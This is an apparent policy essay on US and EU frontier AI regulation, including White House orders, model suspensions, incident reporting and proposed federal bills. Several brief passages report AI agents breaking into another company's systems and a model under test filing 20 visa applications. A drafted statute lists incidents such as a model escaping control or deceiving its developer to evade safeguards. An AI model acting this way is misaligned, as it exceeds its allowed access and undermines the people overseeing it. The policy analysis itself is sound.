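NHTSA published its more ambitious plan, the AV STEP proposal, on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office and too late for his administration to finalize it. The voluntary program would have offered companies an easier route to exemptions from rules written for ordinary cars. In return, participants would have given NHTSA more data and paid for independent assessments of their safety practices. NHTSA had announced the idea in July 2023, eighteen months before the public could comment on a draft. At the end of 2025, it had not issued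 a final rule.

The new leadership has focused instead on exemptions and changes to existing standards. It extended an existing exemption program to American-made vehicles in 2025, and promised faster decisions on exemptions for companies that want to build cars without steering wheels or pedals. In September 2025 the department announced three rulemakings to adapt standards that assume a human driver, including those on gear displays, windshield wipers and lights. Some of these changes make sense under any administration, since a driverless car has little need for windshield wipers. But they remove obstacles to deployment without requiring the data and independent assessments that AV STEP would have required in exchange.

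## What happens when the White House makes frontier AI rules itself?

When the White House makes its own rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, it can adopt or drop them within days or weeks, and outsiders can seldom see or challenge the reasons for them. President Biden's main AI order lasted less than fifteen months. Trump's order of June 2026 disclaimed any licensing of AI models, yet by the end of that month the administration had held back two companies' new models, and only one of those restrictions rested on a specific legal power.

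Normally an agency drafts a rule and OIRA reviews it, but for an executive order the President's staff write the policy and agencies carry it out. OMB first circulates the draft among departments, and the Justice Department considers whether it is lawful. But the White House doesn't have to publish a proposal, estimate costs and benefits, answer comments or disclose who asked for changes. A court would therefore have no record of why the government gets 30 days with a new AI model instead of 90.

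### Biden's order and two Commerce Department rules

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, mostly gave tasks to federal agencies. Its main requirement for AI companies relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President collect information from industry for national defense. A company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its protections against theft of the model, and the results of its safety tests. Commerce was using the Act to collect information within three months.

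In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished it when Biden left office. Trump revoked Biden's order on inauguration day. Three days later, Executive Order 14179 required agencies to review everything they had done under the revoked order. If Commerce had finished the rule, the new administration would at least have had to repeal it separately.

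Commerce did finish another rule in Biden's last week, the "AI Diffusion" rule of January 15, 2025. It required licenses to export advanced AI chips to most of the world, with easier terms for close allies and caps for most other countries. It also restricted exports of the most advanced closed models. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it. On May 13, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

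The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the usual duty to take public comments and from the arbitrary-and-capricious test in court. Biden's officials could therefore issue the rule quickly, and Trump's officials could abandon it without the explanation that *State Farm* requires for an ordinary repeal.

Replacing the rule has proved harder. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed options ranging from a stricter worldwide licensing system to controls aimed at smuggling through particular regions. Commerce sent OIRA a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it 15 days later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The rule was meant to carry out the President's AI plan, but it did not get through White House review on the first attempt. The post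 gives no confirmed reason for the withdrawal. OIRA or another department may have objected, or Commerce may have changed its mind.

### The safeguards that outlived Biden's order

OMB's memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024, governed federal agencies' own use of AI. OMB had taken public comments on a draft, although this was not required. Order 14179 told OMB to revise the memorandum, and M-25-21 replaced it in April 2025. Both versions put their strictest requirements on AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, such as a system that helps decide who receives benefits.

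| Safeguard | M-24-10 (Biden) | M-25-21 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer in each agency | Yes | Yes |
| Public list of the agency's AI uses | Yes | Yes |
| Testing before use | Yes | Yes |
| Written impact assessment | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring and trained human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Human review for people the AI harms | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Specific duty to find and reduce unequal effects | Yes | No |
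| Notice to people the AI harms | Yes | No |
| Chance to choose a human decision instead | Where practicable | No |
| Deadline for compliance | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

Most of these safeguards survived, even though a memorandum is one of the easiest instruments to replace. Congress had asked for some of them. A 2020 law requires OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and a 2022 law requires the public lists. Testing and oversight also protect the agency that uses the software and place little burden on private developers. The new administration mainly dropped safeguards against discrimination and protections for individuals. Regulators loosened lending and hiring rules in much the same way.

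The matching rows overstate the continuity, however, because Trump's memorandum set a deadline sixteen months later. Biden's memorandum generally gave agencies until December 2024 to bring a system into compliance or stop using it, while Trump's gave them until April 2026.

### From 90 days to 30

The second round of White House policy began with Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so a model like it could help banks or hospitals repair their systems or help criminals break into them. Anthropic gave access only to organizations it had screened.

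The White House responded with a draft order, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints in full. Under the draft, developers could choose to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The draft stated that nothing in the section authorized mandatory licensing.

Trump was due to sign the order on May 21. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some company executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's worry that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and make the United States lose its lead over China. Trump told reporters that the order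 could get in the way of that lead.

Twelve days later Trump signed Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two texts and found that the only change that mattered was the shortening of the window from 90 days to 30. Sacks dropped his opposition after that change, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

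Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. Finally, the developer and the government choose the trusted partners that will get the model early, such as companies that run power grids or banks.

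The order does not define a trusted partner or set a date for public release. The Brennan Center asked who would decide if the 30 days ran out while officials and the developer still disagreed about a danger. As the order is written, the developer would decide.

The order also cites no statute. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the order therefore could not lawfully have imposed licensing, even without the disclaimer. That seems right, because a duty on private companies generally needs a basis in law, as Biden's reporting requirement had.

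OIRA's procedure for an expensive rule would have required an agency to compare the 90-day and 30-day windows. Suppose again that a new model is worth $20 billion a year more than the one it replaces, and that a full review delays its release for the whole window. Ninety days would cost about $4.9 billion and 30 days about $1.6 billion. To break even, the longer review would have to cut the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.49 percentage points per model, and the shorter one by 0.16. The extra two months would be worthwhile only if they revealed dangers that the first month had missed.

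Nobody has published such a comparison, so the cut is hard to judge. Loring and colleagues take it as a sign that officials saw the window as harmful to competitiveness rather than as a safeguard. But officials may also have doubted that they could use 90 days well. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that developers recently released six models in three months, and they question whether the government has enough testers to keep up.

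### Two models held back

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version released to the public. Anthropic withdrew both models, probably because it could not easily check every user's nationality. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently warned officials of a way around the models' limits on finding software flaws. The testing process the order called for did not yet exist.

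This restriction was binding because the Commerce Department used its power over exports of sensitive technology, and a company that breaks export controls can face heavy penalties. It is less clear whether answering a foreign user's question counts as exporting the model. A court might have had to decide that if the restriction had lasted longer, but *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that Anthropic strengthened its security and the models came back after 19 days.

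OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, which followed the next day. No statute required the 13-day wait. OpenAI complied but objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

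### A framework, an accord and a demand for reports

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August, about two months after the order, and went over it with the leading companies at the White House on August 4. They did not publish it, and Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, found no clear reason for the secrecy. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

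The known details of the framework come from people who attended or were briefed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said neither condition was clearly defined. Under the framework, companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, they should keep it in a secure environment and limit their own employees' access.

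The limit on employees could be a significant safeguard. A company can use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and OpenAI agents, some running an unreleased model, had broken into another company's systems that summer. But the review starts too late to cover most of that period.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is an odd gap for a safety policy, since a developer can switch off a closed model but can't recall one that people have downloaded. The White House may have had little choice about Chinese open models, because their developers have no reason to volunteer. The exemption helps American developers of open models in some ways, but Nolan reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

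On September 29, Trump and several AI company executives signed a one-page accord. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behavior during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside evaluator, and give the resulting reports to a committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means a company faces no legal penalty for ignoring it. The same day, he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

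Ten days later the White House took a firmer tone. On October 8, Anthropic had told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website. The next day the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that all AI companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. It called this a national security obligation, but its statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Aydogan also mentions no statute authorizing the demand.

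The charter that the task force adopted on October 15 gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. One of its leaders is to build the system for incident reports. According to the White House, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

### Pace, stringency and durability

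| Measure | Legal basis | Penalty for a company | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports under Order 14110 (2023) | Defense Production Act | Yes | Order revoked after less than 15 months |
| AI Diffusion rule (January 2025) | Export Control Reform Act | Yes | Abandoned after four months |
| Order 14409 (June 2026) | No statute named | None | In force |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Export controls | Yes | Lifted after 19 days |
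| Limited release of GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | None; a request | None stated | Ended after 13 days |
| Testing framework (August 2026) | Order 14409 | None known | Still unpublished in October |
| White House accord (September 2026) | None | None | Signed by several companies |
| Demand for incident reports (October 2026) | None stated | None stated | Reporting system planned |

The White House acted much faster than agencies do when they write rules. It demanded AI incident reports a day after Anthropic's disclosure to the State Department, while the cyber incident rule that Congress ordered in 2022 is still under review at OIRA. But the October statement apparently left the hard details, such as what counts as an incident, for later. Until the task force settles them, a careful company may report every odd action its models take, while a less careful one may report almost nothing.

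Strictness is harder to judge, because the written rules are milder than the government's conduct. On paper, Order 14409 demands less of developers than Biden's order did. It requires no reports, and its tests cover only hacking, while Biden's reporting requirement also covered biological risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift of focus from AI safety to security, and warns that dangerous models could be missed if developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow. The accord covers more dangers, including biological and chemical threats, but companies can ignore it without penalty. However, the government never used Biden's order to take a model off the market.

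The two administrations also used different criteria to decide which models to cover. De Mooy points out that a developer can work out how much computing a model will need before training starts, so Biden's 10^26 threshold was easy to apply. But it was a crude measure of danger, since later adjustments can make a model more capable with little extra computing. The NSA's tests should measure danger better, but they are classified. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* notes that most of the developers' own researchers have no security clearance and so may not know whether the order covers the model they are training.

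These measures have little formal protection. A new President could revoke Order 14409 on the first day, and the framework would lose its basis. Loring and colleagues also doubt that the process would last if developers stopped agreeing to it. Such policy can also change within a single presidency. In May 2026 Trump feared that a voluntary review would slow American companies down, and three weeks later the government was taking one of those companies' models off the market.

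The White House's informal power to intervene may outlast any particular safety requirement. OIRA's review survived because every President finds it useful, and the ability to delay a dangerous or embarrassing model with a phone call could survive for the same reason. A successor who revoked the order would still have the export-control law, the classified tests and the precedent of June 2026. This is a guess, since no administration has yet inherited these tools.

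### Is it licensing?

Critics from across the political spectrum call the new system "de facto licensing". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that several steps together created it. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it could hardly treat the government's request as optional. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group generally friendly to the technology industry, argues that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a license.

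The charge is largely right for June and early July, when two of the leading American developers could not offer their newest models to the general public until the government agreed. It probably goes too far as a description of the whole system, because the framework seems to exempt open-weight models and no permanent refusal is publicly known. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate, such as fear of being blamed for a cyberattack.

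Actual licensing would treat companies better in one respect, because a licensing law would normally set criteria and a deadline and give a rejected applicant reasons and a right to appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI had no published version of any of these protections. Export-control law offers little help, since its exemption from ordinary court review also covers restrictions on a single company.

This wide discretion could also let officials punish a company they dislike. In February 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center reports that a federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. Allies of the administration deny that this dispute influenced the June restriction, and the warning about the models' security is a plausible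 reason for it. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether Commerce would have treated another company the same way.

### The case for speed, secrecy and cooperation

The administration's strongest argument is speed, because new models come out much faster than agencies can finish rules. If officials learn that foreign hackers may be able to misuse a model, they can't wait for public comments. But an agency can also issue an urgent rule under the good cause exception and explain itself afterward. An emergency justifies skipping comments at first, but it is a weaker reason to leave the criteria unpublished four months later.

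There are also good reasons to keep some details secret. A published test could show attackers which weaknesses worry the government most, or help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. De Mooy accepts that pre-release review is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified. But export rules have included public thresholds for decades, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government has kept its methods secret. The White House could similarly publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the maximum delay and the number of models it has tested, with little benefit to hackers.

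The administration says it prefers to cooperate with AI companies. When the White House presented the accord, the Vice President praised working with them instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. The developers know their models best, and a company that expects help is more likely to report a problem than one that expects a fine. Anthropic called Order 14409 "an important step" within hours of the signing. But Loring and colleagues point out that a voluntary process mainly attracts developers that already test their models carefully. It is least effective with a company that would rather release a model quickly than find out what the model can do.

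Private cooperation also leaves out most organizations. De Mooy reports that about 100 have early access to the most powerful models, and nobody has published how the government and the developers chose them. A hospital outside the group may have to defend itself against attacks by a model it has never been able to test. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework.

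Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the May draft partly because they thought the alternative was a series of private deals with no stable rules. Trump signed nearly the same text, and the private deals followed anyway. A better test of whether the process is voluntary would be a developer releasing a covered model without offering it for review, which would force the government to decide whether to let the release stand.

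## What would make an AI safety rule last, and when should it be easy to change?

An AI safety rule would probably last longest if Congress wrote the main duty into a statute that took effect without agency action. The details that will become outdated fastest, such as which models the duty covers, should be easier to change. Nobody has measured how much longer each design choice makes a rule last, so the advice below is based on individual precedents and on how the tools for undoing rules work.

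### Choices that make a rule harder to undo

A statute gives the most protection, because neither a President nor an agency can repeal it alone. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a post from the Canary Institute, compares two bodies that investigate accidents. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board in the 1960s, and it has kept working under Presidents of both parties. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which did similar work on cyberattacks, existed only under an executive order. It lasted about three years before the Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025, in the middle of an investigation. Clear statutory wording has also mattered more since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which, as Revesz explains, ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of the statutes they administer. But Congress seldom passes such laws and is slow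 to correct its mistakes.

A statutory deadline lets outsiders sue an agency that does nothing, and it gives the agency more time to find offsets under the ten-for-one order. But the agency can still miss the deadline, as happened with the cyber incident rule. The deadline can also fall at a bad time, as it did for the five rules that Congress canceled soon after advocacy groups forced their release.

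Finishing rules early avoids that trap, and Biden's push to finish priority rules by April 2024 is the best precedent. But to finish early, officials have to pick a few priorities and may have to shorten their analysis.

A full record helps defend a rule in court and helps challenge a later repeal, though it takes longer to build and gives opponents more to attack. It should include the alternatives the agency rejected, since the attempt to end DACA failed in court partly because the government had ignored one.

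If a rule's parts are severable, some can survive when a court strikes down the rest. *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) shows what can happen otherwise. The EPA had written an air pollution rule for 23 states, and courts put it on hold in 12 of them. The Supreme Court then sided with challengers from the other states because, in its view, the agency had not explained how the rule would stay cost-effective with so few states left. Revesz thinks the EPA had explained this. An agency can reduce the risk by raising severability in the proposal, so that people can comment on it. Making the parts severable limits how the agency can design the rule, since they can't depend heavily on each other.

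General wording helps a rule keep up with technology, as the 2011 bank guidance did when banks took up machine learning. Several AI laws and bills take this approach by requiring developers to write and publish their own safety plans. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an earlier post from the Canary Institute, praises one such bill for not fixing the safety practices of 2026 in law. But general wording also lets developers comply by doing very little. According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, Elon Musk's company xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones plan, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

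Rules that several agencies issue jointly take longer to remove, but the difference is smaller now that the White House can direct most of those agencies. Joint rules are also slow to write. The home valuation rule took 14 years.

Finally, companies may defend a rule once they have paid to comply with it. In 2018 the power industry's trade groups told the EPA that their members had already spent more than $18 billion to comply with Obama's mercury limits, and asked the agency to keep the limits. The first Trump administration withdrew the legal finding behind the limits but left them in place. Compliance spending protects bad rules too, and large companies may defend an expensive rule because it keeps out smaller competitors.

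### One duty, drafted twice

Suppose the White House wants AI companies to report serious incidents. An executive demand, much like the one it issued in October 2026, might read:

> Every AI company must promptly report and fix serious security incidents involving its models. The Super Intelligence Force will receive the reports. This is a national security obligation.

A durable version would start with a statute:

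> A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must report a serious incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. An incident is serious if somebody steals the model's weights, the model escapes its developer's control, the model deceives its developer outside a test to get around safeguards, or the model causes a death or serious injury. This duty begins 180 days after enactment, even if the department has not issued a rule. Until the department sets another method, developers may report by email. The department may by rule raise or lower the threshold, add kinds of incident and set the form of reports. It must review these choices every two years and publish its reasons. If a court strikes down one of these provisions, the others stay in force.

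A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The 72-hour figure and much of the definition follow the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July.

The third provision matters most. Congress delayed the cyber incident reporting duty until there was a final rule, so companies still don't have to report under it more than four and a half years later. Under the draft above, companies would have to report even if a delay at Commerce or OIRA left the form of the reports unsettled. The duty would also remain if a later Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel the department's rule, because that act applies only to agency rules.

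| | Executive demand | Statute that waits for a rule | Statute with its own duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| When companies must start reporting | At once, on paper | About three years after enactment at the usual pace | 180 days after enactment |
| Who decides what counts as an incident | The White House, perhaps later | The agency | Congress, with additions by the agency |
| Penalty | None stated | Yes, if Congress provides one | Yes, if Congress provides one |
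| Who can end it | The President, in a day | The agency, Congress or a court | Congress or a court |

The FRONTIER Act comes close to the last column. Its one weak point is that companies would have to file through a system that Commerce is supposed to build within 180 days. If Commerce never built it, a company could argue that it had nowhere to report.

The bill's deadlines for rules are also too short. Commerce would have 180 days to put three sets of rules through notice and comment. Two full OIRA reviews can take 180 days, and the usual comment period adds 60. Commerce would have to get OIRA to hurry, miss the deadline, or skip public comment and make the rules easier to attack in court. Eighteen months would be more realistic, and a late rule would do less harm if the basic duty already applied.

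When it writes the rule, Commerce should compare several reporting deadlines and explain its choice. Another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would give developers seven days, and California gives them fifteen. Commerce should also decide whether a model that breaks out of a test environment has escaped its developer's control. The Canary Institute thinks the FRONTIER Act already covers such a case but wants the text to be explicit.

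Congress should also exempt the reports from the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980. Otherwise OIRA could question the reporting form at least every three years, as it can with NHTSA's crash reports.

The timetable leaves out the years it may take to pass the statute. An executive demand is still useful as a stopgap, especially if officials record which definitions caused confusion.

### State laws and attempts to override them

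State laws don't go through OIRA, and a new President can't repeal them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans. All frontier developers must also report critical incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for incident reports, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

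These laws share one advantage of the durable draft, because legislators wrote the reporting duty into the statute. They are weaker on the detailed technical rules that come afterward. Bullock argues that no state can match the federal government's experience in writing such rules. RAISE gives New York's financial regulator some power to write them, but the regulator may struggle to supervise software companies in California.

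The greater threat to these laws comes from the federal government. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December Trump signed an executive order aimed at the same laws, and the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs the courts or Congress to do it.

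Congress has considered two versions of an override of state AI laws. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but only for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock liked the federal duties in the draft but thought its override was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good.

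Their FRONTIER Act, introduced seven weeks later, is narrower. It would override state duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois law as the targets. But the bill drops the three-year limit, and the Canary Institute points out that nothing makes the override depend on the federal duties. If a court struck down the federal reporting duty, the states might still be unable to enforce theirs, which would leave no reporting duty in effect.

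One sentence could fix this by stating that the override applies only while the matching federal duty is in force. SB 53 has a less drastic solution, which lets California's emergency office recognize a federal reporting requirement as equivalent, so that a developer that follows it also satisfies the state's requirement.

### Europe's review board and its postponed deadlines

The European Union's closest equivalent to OIRA is the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the impact assessments that the European Commission prepares for its proposed laws. The Board judges the analysis but does not edit the proposed law. It publishes its opinions once the Commission adopts a proposal, so outsiders can see what it objected to.

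The Board rejected the first assessment for the AI Act after a meeting in December 2020. The Commission revised it substantially, won approval in March 2021 and proposed the Act a month later. The rejection therefore delayed the Act by about three months, much less than the long holds at OIRA.

However, the Board reviewed only the assessment of the 2021 proposal, which had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Those rules are the part of the Act that matters most for frontier AI. The European Parliament and the member governments added them during negotiations, partly in response to ChatGPT, without sending the Board a new assessment.

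The Act became law in August 2024, and most duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, were due to apply on August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect six days before that deadline, on July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027. The National Law Review reported that it also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The Commission had proposed the change only eight months earlier, after the technical standards that companies needed fell behind schedule. It did so without a full impact assessment.

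Statutes can change too, and postponing one can be much quicker than passing it. But the European Parliament and EU member governments had to agree publicly to postpone duties under the AI Act, whereas the EEOC could delete its AI guidance within a week. The Act's staggered deadlines made the postponement easier because companies had not yet had to comply with those duties.

The amendment did not change the incident reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a separate code of practice suggests deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The Commission can revise the code without amending the Act, much as Commerce could revise its rule under the draft above.

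### What the federal bills would settle

Five proposals from mid-to-late 2026 divide the decisions between Congress and the executive branch differently. They are the two House bills above, a shutdown bill described in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and a bill that senators were negotiating.

| Proposal | What Congress would fix | What it would leave to officials |
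|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Seven-day limit; kinds of incident, including near misses; penalties of up to $2 million a day | Which models and developers it covers; further kinds of incident |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 threshold; 72-hour limit; yearly audits; penalties of up to $1 million a day | Minimum content of safety plans; licensing of outside evaluators; higher thresholds |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A duty to report incidents and to be able to shut models down | When to order a shutdown |
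| Anthropic's draft | How much harm must threaten before the government can block a model | Whether to act on evaluators' warnings |
| Senate draft | A duty to design models to prevent catastrophes | Whether to block a release, subject to challenge in court |

The AI Incident Reporting Act has the most detailed list of incidents, but nobody would have to report until Commerce had decided which models to cover. A reluctant administration could prevent the reporting requirement from ever applying by never deciding. The bill also bars governments from using a report to regulate the developer that sent it. That would encourage honest reports, but it might stop Commerce from using them as evidence for a stricter rule. An exception for preventing risks to public safety could allow Commerce to use some reports this way.

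The FRONTIER Act defines its coverage in its text, so it depends less on who runs the Commerce Department, though it still depends on them for money and staff. The Canary Institute notes that the bill provides no funding and would let the Secretary of Commerce choose the official in charge without Senate confirmation. That official also could not demand documents after an incident.

Its emergency powers would change more. Commerce could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or 90 days on a final one. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court, and no other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. Anthropic had none of these protections in June 2026, when Commerce used export controls against its models.

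Anthropic's draft bill sets a similar bar: an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have.

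None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate negotiations had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Any bill that hasn't passed by January 3, 2027 lapses with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Some members are already preparing for the next Congress, and on November 19 three House members from both parties published an outline for a broad AI safety bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

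### What the midterms change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). With those majorities, an ordinary AI bill would need five Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and then Trump's signature. If Trump vetoed it and everyone voted, Democrats would need 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate to override the veto. They would need the same number to override a veto if they tried to cancel one of the administration's repeals under the Congressional Review Act.

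Congress can investigate without Trump's consent. WilmerHale, a law firm, expects hearings, document requests and subpoenas about AI policy, which could make the unpublished testing framework public. The new Senate majority can also reject nominees. Both houses can attach conditions to spending bills, and Trump could not veto those conditions without risking the rest of the funding.

The new majorities can also refuse to pass an override of state laws, so the election probably does more to protect SB 53 and RAISE than to create a federal duty. But Trahan and some other Democrats have supported an override in exchange for federal rules, so that protection is incomplete. Trump may be most likely to sign federal rules as part of such a bargain, because his administration wants the override.

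### The case for rules that are easy to change

AI changes so quickly that a lasting mistake in a rule could do more harm than a reversible one. Suppose a badly designed duty costs developers $500 million a year and prevents nothing. The total cost is $500 million if an agency can fix it in a year, but $3 billion if Congress takes six years. A rule can also become too weak, and if it is in a statute that is hard to amend, people remain unprotected while assuming that the law has dealt with the danger.

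Winter and Bullock develop this argument in an essay summarized by the Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI (2026). Under their strategy of "radical optionality", governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the expertise, sources of information and legal powers they may need later. The argument depends on uncertainty about which dangers will appear and on the claim that competent institutions take years to build.

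Whatever makes a rule easy to correct also makes it easy to remove, because an official would follow the same procedure to repair a reporting rule as to gut it. The available tools differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts.

A sunset clause ends a rule unless somebody renews it. This suits a drastic measure based on evidence that may soon be out of date, such as the FRONTIER Act's 90-day suspension of a model. It is risky for a safeguard meant to be permanent, because opponents only have to block the renewal. The anti-terrorism standards for chemical plants ended that way in 2023. A sunset clause is better suited to an override of state laws, because the states would regain their powers when it expired.

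A scheduled review leaves the rule in force. SB 53 requires a state department to advise legislators every year on whether the law's definitions need updating, and the FRONTIER Act would make Commerce review its rules on safety plans annually. But officials can complete every review without changing anything.

Thresholds that an agency can update are even faster to change, but it matters whether the agency can both raise and lower them. The FRONTIER Act requires Commerce to consider more efficient training methods when it reviews the 10^26 threshold, but allows it only to raise the number. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take a quarter of that in two years, so it would no longer be covered even though it would be just as dangerous. The EU's equivalent threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can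 raise or lower it unless Parliament or the member governments object.

An administration could also abuse a threshold that can move both ways by raising it until the law covered nobody. Congress could limit each change to a factor of ten and require public comments. It could also let Commerce cover a particular model below the threshold if tests showed it had dangerous abilities.

LawAI also describes an "automatability trigger", under which a rule would take effect only once AI could check compliance cheaply. In one example, an export rule would wait for a tool that wrongly flagged or missed no more than 1% of models and cost no more than $10,000 per check. This would reduce the burden of regulating early. But the Commerce Secretary would decide when such a tool existed, and LawAI acknowledges that a hostile administration could delay that decision.

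The two sides of this argument mostly agree on incident reporting. A report is a small burden, and the information is useful whether the government later tightens its rules or drops them. LawAI's head of US policy called for mandatory reporting in August 2026, even though LawAI favors flexibility. So the duty to report belongs in a statute, while a rule should set the form and the threshold. Orders to stop a model should expire quickly unless officials can justify them again. Mandatory testing is the hardest case, because what counts as a good test may change every few months. Congress could require developers to test for a short list of catastrophic dangers and leave the methods to the agency, but a later administration could then choose tests that every model passes.
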